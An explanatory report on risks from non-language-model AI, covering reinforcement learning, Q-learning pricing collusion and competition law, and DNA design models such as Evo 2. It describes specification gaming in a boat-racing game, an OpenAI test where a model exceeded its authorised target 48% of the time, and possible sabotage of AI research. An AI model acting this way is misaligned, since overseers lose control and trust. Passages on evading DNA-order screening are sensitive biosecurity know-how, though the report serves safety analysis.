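# AI systems other than language models: the risks they may pose and the institutions and incentives proposed to keep them aligned with human values

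## What counts as a non-LLM system, and why its risks may differ

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program built from many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers first train it to predict human text, often with images or audio, and then refine it with further training. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Most AI safety research and most law on highly capable AI are written with systems like these in mind.

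A non-LLM system is any AI system whose main abilities do not come from learning to predict human language. Sellers use software that learns which prices earn the most, Waymo's cars run on models that learn from real and simulated driving, and biologists use models that propose new proteins. Some researchers expect a non-LLM system to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do what people can do across most fields, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed people's abilities in those fields. If they are right, safety techniques and laws that work for LLMs may work poorly for the most dangerous systems. Even if they are wrong, narrower non-LLM systems can still do harm.

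### Training, reward and alignment

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people affected by it want or value. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that its moves tend to lead to checkmate whatever the opponent does, and "pursues" here doesn't imply an inner life.

What a system pursues depends a good deal on how developers train it. In imitation learning, they train it to produce what humans produced in the same situation. The first stage of LLM training is imitation learning on an enormous scale. The network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and training adjusts the network to make the word the human writer chose more likely.

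Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function turns what happens into a number, and training makes the actions that led to higher numbers more likely. Training typically increases the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward a hundred steps away counts for almost nothing at γ = 0.9 but keeps about nine-tenths of its value at γ = 0.999, so with the higher γ the system can learn to take a loss now for a gain much later.

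An RL system can learn without being shown good actions, so it can find strategies that no human knows, and also ones that no human wanted. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the boats went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This is called specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want.

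A world model is a learned component that predicts how a situation will change, often as a result of an action. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*, traces much of the current work to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should learn a simulation of its environment and practise inside it before acting. A world model on its own can forecast what happens if a child runs into the street, but something else must decide to brake.

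### A boundary of degree

The test for whether a system is an LLM is where its abilities come from, and the answer can be "partly".

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a clear example of a non-LLM system. It learned chess without any human language, using reinforcement learning to improve by playing against itself from the rules alone. According to Transformer, it beat Stockfish, the engine that grandmasters train against, without training on examples of chess games.

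A DNA model is harder to classify. Its developers train a network to predict missing or next letters in long strings of the four genetic letters, which is very nearly how LLMs are trained. But these strings were produced by evolution rather than written by people, so the model picks up regularities about what works in living cells and nothing about what people say, want or approve of. Judged by the source of its abilities, it is a non-LLM system.

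An LLM that undergoes long RL begins as an imitator. Developers then give it tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems or proofs, and reward it for correct answers. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that most of the models' knowledge still comes from the first stage. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in barnoldlaw (2026), *AI Safety*, also finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Such a system is a hybrid because it combines a language model with another source of ability, such as long RL or a separate planner. It is hard to measure how much of the ability comes from each source, so there is no sharp line between LLM and non-LLM systems, and a law that needs one will have to draw it arbitrarily.

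A system's risks may depend on where its abilities come from. The older case for worrying about AI, which Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made famous, rests on two claims. Orthogonality is the claim that ability and good goals vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue almost anything. Instrumental convergence is the claim that resources, power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so very different systems might all seek them. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) contrasts this picture with the LLMs that companies actually built. A system that gets its intelligence by imitating people probably also gets roughly human goals. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, made a similar point to Transformer. He said that human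 text seems to give a model values that developers can tweak towards honesty and helpfulness, while a system that learns only from its own experience has no such starting point.

This argument is plausible, but it rests more on casual observation than on measurement. It also gets weaker as the RL stage grows. AI Frontiers likens the training of reasoning models to AlphaZero's and warns that their goals may drift away from human ones. Some evidence suggests that starting from human text guarantees little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. OpenAI reports 0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which would mean that drift is correctable, though the company designed the test.

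The argument also does not apply to a DNA model, which has practically no goals. Its danger lies in what a person does with the output. Risks vary among non-LLM systems, and the main thing these systems have in common is that human text has not shaped what they do.

### Which safety methods need language

Several of the methods that developers now rely on work only with systems that process language. An LLM often writes out intermediate steps before its answer, known as its chain of thought, and an overseer can read them for signs of trouble. AlphaZero produces evaluations of positions, with no written reasoning to inspect. Developers can also write down principles and train an LLM to revise its answers to follow them, but this requires a system that can process sentences. Similarly, an operator can tell an LLM agent to leave a database alone. To change what a pricing algorithm does, the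 operator has to change its reward function, its data or the actions open to it.

Behavioural tests look more portable, because a tester can put a system in a situation and record what it does without knowing how it works inside. Tests for dangerous capabilities, or for whether a system behaves well only when observed, could in principle run on any architecture. But many existing tests consist of English conversations. They would carry over to a future general system that reads and writes, whatever its design, and hardly at all to a model that reads and generates genetic sequences.

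Some interpretability work, the study of what happens inside a network, may also apply to non-LLM systems. One common technique breaks a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time, and labels each by the inputs that activate it. This technique doesn't depend on language. Any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task, and a few active components are easier to follow than thousands. There is also a hypothesis, far from established, that different networks trained on the same world develop similar internal representations. If it holds, researchers might be able to translate an unfamiliar system's representations into those of an LLM, and then into English.

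Experimental designs may be the field's most lasting product. Researchers have trained LLMs to have a hidden objective and then asked a second team to find it. They have also put models in environments with exploitable rewards to see whether learning to cheat spreads to other behaviour. Researchers could repeat both studies on any new kind of system they can train.

Generalisation, the way a system extends its training to new cases, could undermine all this. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in LLMs might predict nothing about a differently built system, even one that can answer every item. A flaw that researchers deliberately train into a system might also look quite different from the same flaw arising by accident. Nobody can say in advance how bad the mismatch would be.

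LLM safety work is also useful indirectly. If LLMs do much of the research that produces their successors, a misaligned LLM could sabotage or steer that research, while a reliable one could help make the successor safe but could equally help build it sooner. Overall, today's LLM safety research would be fairly useful for a future general system and is least useful for the narrow non-LLM systems already in use.

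### The dispute over scaling

Whether the risks of non-LLM systems are urgent depends partly on whether LLMs remain the leading form of AI. Sceptics doubt that scaling LLMs, by adding data, computing power and network size, can produce general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cites a survey published in March 2025 by a professional association of AI researchers, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The reasons included weak long-term planning, poor causal reasoning, no continual learning and little contact with the physical world.

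LLM sceptics disagree about what to build. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs are a dead end. He is building world models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants those too, along with neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, he complains that the field has wasted years and fortunes since he urged this in 2020. Steven Byrnes thinks LLMs will not reach ASI and expects a brain-like design to succeed instead.

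Investors have put money behind the doubts. LeCun's company and that of David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research, have each raised over $1 billion, Transformer reports. So has World Labs, the world-model company of the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. The chip maker AMD now plans to buy World Labs, according to McCallion (2026), in *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs*. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research labs that raised $23 billion in total, though some of these work with LLMs. Investors' willingness to bet on an alternative doesn't show that one works, and fewer than 35% of the 29 labs had released a commercial product.

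The reply is that LLMs keep improving, and the past year's results have weakened the sceptics' case. Brookings said in July 2025 that LLMs no longer showed the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports strong results on a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. It did this partly by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, which closely resembles the symbolic world model that was supposed to require a different kind of AI. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2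 Astra, in November 2026. By the company's own figures, relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

These results don't resolve LeCun's complaint about the physical world, because they come from small abstract games rather than kitchens or factories. OpenAI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, so the results show that hybrids built around a language model can do a lot, but they are weaker evidence for text prediction alone.

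### How soon a new paradigm might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument the sceptics' premise that AGI needs an invention as big as the LLM. He estimates how long that invention will take using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will last about T more. He gives his results without the formula, but the derivation is short.

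Suppose the present is a random moment in the gap between one paradigm and the next. T years have passed and an unknown R years remain, so the elapsed fraction of the gap, T/(T + R), is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next paradigm arrives within t years exactly when that fraction is at least T/(T + t), which has probability 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t). Transformers, the network design behind LLMs, date from 2017, so T = 9, and the chance of a new paradigm within three years is 3/12, or 25%.

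The wait depends heavily on the starting point. Alexander works it out for two starting points, transformers and deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). The other rows apply the formula to his dates for other landmarks.

| Last comparable invention | T in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | Years until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | about 20 |
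| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | about 5 |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | under 1 |

The formula gives a much less alarming estimate if the missing idea is assumed to be as fundamental as the multi-layer network than if it is assumed to be a refinement of the LLM. It also assumes that nothing else is known about the timing. Alexander notes that easy discoveries come first, but replies that the number of researchers has grown to compensate. There is also a delay between invention and use, which was five years from the transformer to ChatGPT. He expects a shorter delay next time because the computing power already exists. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) casts doubt on this by arguing that scaling succeeds only when many components work well at once. A new design might therefore go unused for years while the components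 it lacks are developed.

There is also a tension within the post. Alexander argues that AI companies will not gamble on a new paradigm while LLMs still turn computing power into results, and that they will try existing proposals once LLMs stall. If so, the date of a new paradigm depends on when LLMs stall, and the present cannot be treated as a random moment. The 25% figure is also only the chance that a comparable invention arrives, not that it produces AGI.

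So the number is uncertain, but it is still useful against the inference Alexander set out to attack, that there is plenty of time because LLMs won't get there. A law can easily take three years to draft, pass and bring into force, and even the 16% in the deep-learning row is a lot to leave uncovered.

### Four questions for any institution

Laws, a ban, outside inspection, liability and rules for AI agents themselves are all possible ways to keep such systems aligned with human values. We can ask four questions to judge whether any of them would work for a non-LLM system.

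1. Does it cover the system? A definition that mentions language, or generality, may leave out a DNA model or a pricing algorithm. So may a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Regulators count that compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer.
2. Can anyone see the failure in time? With no written reasoning to read, an inspector has behavioural tests, partial interpretability and the record of what has already gone wrong.
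3. Who pays? The answer decides who has a reason to prevent the harm, and whether the victims of a very large accident would get anything.
4. Does it still work when the developer is small and compute is cheap? An institution designed around a few giant companies may have no grip on a twenty-person lab. Some alternatives would be easy to spot, since Goldman reports that world models need far more computing power to train than today's language models. A paradigm that learned as efficiently as a person does might need very little.

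## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software is cheap to train and already common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Older programs follow rules that a person wrote, such as "stay just below the cheapest rival". Newer ones can use reinforcement learning to find their own rules. The worry is that several of these programs, each rewarded only for its owner's profit, will settle on prices well above the competitive level without anyone telling them to.

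A pricing algorithm that learns to keep prices high is misaligned with buyers, because its reward function doesn't include their interests. This differs from specification gaming because the algorithm's owner gets the profit they wanted.

### How a Q-learner sets a price

Q-learning is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds a number, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted profit from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. The program usually takes the action with the highest number in the current row. Sometimes it picks at random, since it can't learn about a price it never tries, but it does this less often as training goes on.

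After each period the program updates one cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here π is the profit just earned, δ is the discount factor (γ in the general RL formula), and α is the learning rate, which sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

Take two sellers who each pay 1 to make a unit and charge 1.78. Each earns about 0.32 per period, so with δ = 0.95, staying at 1.78 forever is worth 0.32/(1 − 0.95) = 6.40. Suppose one seller's table overrates undercutting and gives a cut to 1.62 a value of 6.50. The program tries the cut and earns 0.35. It is now in the situation "I charged 1.62 and my rival charged 1.78", and suppose the best number in that row is only 6.10, because the rival has tended to respond to low prices with low prices. With α = 0.15 the update gives

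0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.45.

If the same thing happens twice more, the estimate falls to 6.40 and then to 6.36, and the program goes back to choosing 1.78. (The profits come from the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues used, but the table entries are invented for illustration.) The program has recorded only that a price cut tends to lead to lower profits later, and it has no concept of a rival or a threat.

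### The experiment

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learners in a simulated market for similar but not identical products. In each period, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the period before. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each program's table had 3,375 cells, one for each price it could choose after each pair. If each seller maximised its profit for the current period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.473. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.925. Both figures come from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), in which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the experiment.

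Calvano and colleagues measured success by the share of the extra monopoly profit that the programs captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the main case, 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, Δ dropped to 16%, so the programs could learn to compete when they gave little weight to future profits.

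*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that many economists count high prices as collusion only when each seller keeps its price up because a cut would provoke retaliation and lose more money than it gained. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues waited until the two programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period and left the other free to respond. The other program cut its own price in the next period, from 1.78 to about 1.54 in a typical case. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it, typically by 3 to 4%. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

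### Objections and later tests

With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. A firm could train its program in simulation, where a whole session takes seconds, but the program would then face unfamiliar rivals in the market. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. Δ then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though to a somewhat lower level. With prices changing every five minutes, that could still mean months of lower profits.

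*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a neural network replaced the Q-learning table. The networks reached high prices sooner, and prices stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten sellers. But when a network faced an ordinary Q-learner, it exploited the Q-learner and the two did not collude. Real competitors may well use different software. Real markets also change, and in the original experiment, letting one seller enter and leave at random cut Δ to below 60% and made many price cuts profitable. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

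Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, switched learning off and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which is a cooperative move if anything. The rival still lowered its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same resting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance, not only a price cut. They also calculated the best possible strategy against each frozen rival, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy. On this account, prices stay high because neither program learns the more profitable strategy of undercutting the other.

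This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which about half of the pairs were already playing a best response and the average shortfall was 0.2%. The two studies also trained their algorithms differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million steps and restarted play every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until both strategies had stayed unchanged for 100,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated their checks on only five pairs trained in the original way, so the 17.5% figure is somewhat uncertain. The response to a price rise is better supported, because an earlier team found it in the same market.

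Whether a threat keeps prices high matters to a regulator, even though buyers pay the same either way. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that Q-learners can lock in high prices permanently without punishment. An investigator who forces a price cut and looks for retaliation could therefore clear programs that overcharge. One possible remedy is to make sellers change their software. In the audit, pairing programs with ones they had not trained with reduced the price excess by 80% when learning was off, but much of the excess comes back when learning is on, as Calvano and colleagues found.

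### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly, because they did not know which ones had bought the software. Most of these changes happened around the time it became widely available.

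Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software precisely when its local market is changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A national decision affects whether a station gets the software but should have little to do with local conditions. This technique, known as instrumental variables, is reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

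In the working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. Stations with a local monopoly saw no such rise. If the software had merely helped owners to forecast demand, monopolists should have gained too. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted, and rose by 28% when both did. (A margin is the difference between price and cost, so the price at the pump rose by much less than 28%.)

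The pattern is what one would expect if the programs had learned to keep prices high together, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the researchers observed prices and not the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the same researchers, raises the possibility of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. Two stations that bought the same program might have ended up with high prices because of how the vendor built it, with no learning between them, and that would call for different laws than learned coordination would.

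### Why competition law can miss it

US price-fixing law requires an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* notes that sellers, whether people or algorithms, generally break no law if they coordinate without communicating. Prosecutors could charge the poster sellers in the *Topkins* case because they had agreed on prices and then written code to carry out the agreement, but two Q-learners whose prices drift up to 1.78 leave no evidence of an agreement.

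There were decent reasons for this leniency. People find it hard to coordinate without talking, and a court that caught them doing so would struggle to say what they should do differently. Calvano and colleagues think that coordinating without talking may not be as hard for algorithms. They also point out that software gives investigators a new option, because an agency can demand a copy and test it in a simulated market. This would be an advantage over questioning executives if regulators could agree on what to test for.

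Most of the legal action of 2025 and 2026 concerns a different arrangement, in which competitors give data to one vendor, whose program recommends a price to each. RealPage, a Texas company, sells such software to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to set rents and included features that limited rent cuts. The settlement proposed in November 2025 bars the software from using competitors' nonpublic data when it calculates rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

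*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continues, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that another federal judge gave final approval in October to settlements of about $360 million with renters who had accused dozens of landlords of using the software to fix rents.

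California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The section does not define coercion, and Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) warns companies about the resulting uncertainty. AB 325 also makes lawsuits easier to start. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint must make an agreement plausible but no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

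New York's law covers only housing but goes further. Under the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects rents or similar data from two or more separate landlords, processes them and recommends terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, even if nobody finds an actual one. The ban makes no exception for public data, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025). RealPage has challenged the law on free-speech grounds, and in March 2026 the state was still asking the court to dismiss the suit, according to Monterose's *NY Pushes Bid To Nix RealPage's Suit Over Rental Pricing Law* (2026).

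Sellers might each train their own Q-learner, with no link between them except the prices they can all see. The RealPage settlement binds one company and does not address this case. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that AB 325 does not affect firms' own proprietary tools. Even if two sellers licensed the same Q-learner, and so arguably shared a common pricing algorithm, a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. New York's definition might cover a landlord's in-house program that reads the advertised rents of several rivals. It would probably not cover one that learns only from the landlord's own rents and vacancies, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite experiments in which simple programs with no ability to punish still reached high prices.

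So independent learning is mostly outside these rules, and a compute threshold would be no help with programs that train in seconds.

### Steering buyers towards price cuts

Another approach is to change the market so that high prices are no longer profitable. An online marketplace decides which products a buyer sees first. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices.

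The demand formula from the Q-learning experiment shows why this might work. When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns a profit of 0.32. A seller who cuts its price to 1.74 earns 0.34, a gain too small to justify risking a price war. If the platform showed buyers only the cheaper product, the seller would earn 0.55 from the same cut.

Giving sellers more to gain from cutting prices may not be enough. Very patient sellers care little about one good period if years of low prices follow. Sellers can also take turns being the cheaper one, so that each gets the extra buyers half the time and the price hardly falls. Johnson and colleagues call this rotating demand, and in their simulations the rules that dealt with it took sellers' past behaviour into account. For example, a platform might let a seller that cut its price keep the best position for as long as the price stays down. The gain from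 cutting then lasts, and a seller that gives up the position can't count on getting it back.

In the simulations, these history-based rules stopped the pricing algorithms from sharing out the profits and led to low prices. In the theoretical model, steering could undermine collusion even among infinitely patient sellers. A platform can run such a rule with little information, without proving that sellers agreed to collude or inspecting their code. But it has to favour some sellers over others, and the sellers who lose out may well contest this. Johnson and colleagues also found that steering could raise the platform's own payoff, so some marketplaces might adopt it without a legal duty. Steering is harder to apply to petrol stations, because drivers can see the price from the road and no platform decides which station they pass.

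## Models that design genomes and proteins

A biological design model is an AI model that is trained on DNA or protein sequences and predicts or proposes new ones. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, written A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein, and proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells. Researchers use these models to estimate which mutations cause disease and to look for new medicines. The worry is that someone could use one to design a dangerous virus or toxin. Unlike a pricing algorithm, a design model has no reward function to correct, so most remedies lie outside the model.

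### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a large, well-documented example. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two main versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, and it can take in a million at once. The training data came from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025).

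Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, combines convolution and attention, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. Convolution slides a learned filter along the sequence. Attention compares letters directly, however far apart they are, but doubling the length of the sequence roughly quadruples the computation. *Transformer models in genomics* notes that most DNA models built for very long sequences replace or supplement attention for this reason.

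Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter. Its predictions also give a probability for a whole sequence:

P(sequence) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

To judge a mutation, a researcher computes this probability with and without the change and takes the difference of the logarithms:

Δ = log P(mutated) − log P(original)

If the model gave the original letter a probability of 0.9 and the mutated letter 0.01, and nothing else changed, Δ would be ln(0.01/0.9), or about −4.5. A strongly negative Δ suggests that the mutation is harmful, because the mutated sequence looks unlike those that evolution has tended to keep.

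*Beyond the Black Box* tried this on a gene linked to an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. Evo 2 had no special training on the gene, yet it gave a randomly chosen harmful variant a worse score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 80% of the time. Only 13 of the 309 variants were harmless, so the figure is rough. On a set of 39 variants, the specialised model AlphaMissense did much better, with 94% against Evo 2's 71%.

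Evo 2 can also write DNA by choosing a likely next letter, adding it to the sequence and repeating. But *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) found that Evo 2 could not distinguish the elements that regulate how chromosomes fold from random controls.

Evo 2 is a non-LLM system because it learned from genomes rather than human language, although some papers call models like it "DNA large language models". Users also cannot ask it a question in English or tell it what a sequence is for.

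### Working viruses and missed orders

Two studies account for much of the recent concern. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Laboratory tests yielded 16 working phages. One of them used a protein only distantly related to its counterpart in ΦX174, the natural phage used as the template. The study first circulated in 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

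A review of the early version on PREreview, a site for commentary on unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work but complained that the researchers had not compared the models with simpler methods. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the AI contributed.

Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In the other study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether the software still flagged them. It missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The Microsoft-led team then worked with the software's makers on a patch, and in a second trial the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

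Neither study shows that AI can design a virus that infects people. Phages do not infect people, and Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* describes ΦX174 as so well studied that researchers can easily see what is new in a design. The screening study tested computer predictions and did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Turning a digital design into a pathogen also takes a lot of difficult laboratory work, though AI may be making some of it easier. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

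So the phage result is good evidence that design tools are improving, and weak evidence about how dangerous they are today.

### What "alignment" means without a goal

Evo 2 has practically no goals to align, so the danger comes from what its users intend to do with it. Making the model better at producing what users want would not reduce that danger, because it would also make the model more useful to a terrorist.

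Developers can train an LLM to refuse a request that reveals a bad purpose. Evo 2's input is a string of DNA letters with no stated purpose, and a string from a vaccine laboratory may look the same as one from an attacker. An LLM agent that operates a design tool for someone could refuse harmful requests, but this only works if the person can't run the tool directly.

With these models, the conflict of values is between the user and everyone else, so keeping them aligned means controlling what goes into them, who can use them and which of their designs people turn into physical DNA.

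### Leaving data out

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Microbiologist reports that Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. They kept phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. When prompted for the excluded viruses, Evo 2 produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

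Excluding certain viruses is a small burden for the developer. It mainly hinders scientists who study those viruses to treat or prevent disease, because the model is less useful to them.

Leaving data out of a model's training is a weak safeguard because someone else can add the data back by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch. Evo 2's developers released its weights (the trained parameters), code and training resources, so anyone with the skill can fine-tune it. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) reports that roughly one in five biological models is a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and warns that safeguards may collapse once AI coding agents make fine-tuning easy.

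That warning is about how much effort fine-tuning will take, not how much of an excluded ability it would restore. The random output doesn't settle that question either, because it came from the model as released. It's safer to assume that exclusion raises the skill an attacker needs than that it removes the ability permanently.

Most developers have not done even this much. Shaping Tomorrow cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found documented safeguards for 3.2% of 1,196 biological models, and for 1.4% of those that were not large language models. Some developers may have safeguards they never documented, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

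### Managed access

A developer can also use managed access, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting only approved people use the model. This addresses the problem of purpose more directly than leaving data out does, because the developer can ask applicants who they are and what they are working on. Managed access also lets the developer keep dangerous data in the model for the researchers who need it.

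The developer has to pay for servers and for staff to vet applicants. Researchers wait longer for access, and those without a well-known institution behind them may not get it at all. A university group that trains a model with grant money may have nobody to do the vetting.

Managed access fails if an approved user lies, if someone steals the weights, or if another developer openly releases a similar model. It is also hard to introduce once people have downloaded a model, because nobody can recall their copies. The researcher who scored the blood-vessel gene used a copy of Evo 2 hosted by the chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia could add checks at any time, but anyone it turned away could use a downloaded copy instead.

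Governments have so far put more effort into monitoring these models than into controlling access to them. A US policy from July on high-risk life sciences calls for monitoring the dangers of AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The EU's proposed Biotech Act would create an advisory group whose tasks would include monitoring risks from biological AI models (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*).

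### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer has to be turned into physical DNA before it can infect anyone. Most laboratories buy their DNA from synthesis companies, so those companies have a chance to stop a dangerous order, whichever model produced the design. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how this screening works. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

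Screening of synthetic DNA orders began before these AI models existed. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and in the mid-2000s private groups wrote the first screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that screening orders by comparing them with known threats works less well as AI makes it easier to write sequences that do the same thing but look different. The Microsoft-led patch helped, but somebody has to keep paying for new ones. A customer might also split an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole. Buyers can bypass the companies by using benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

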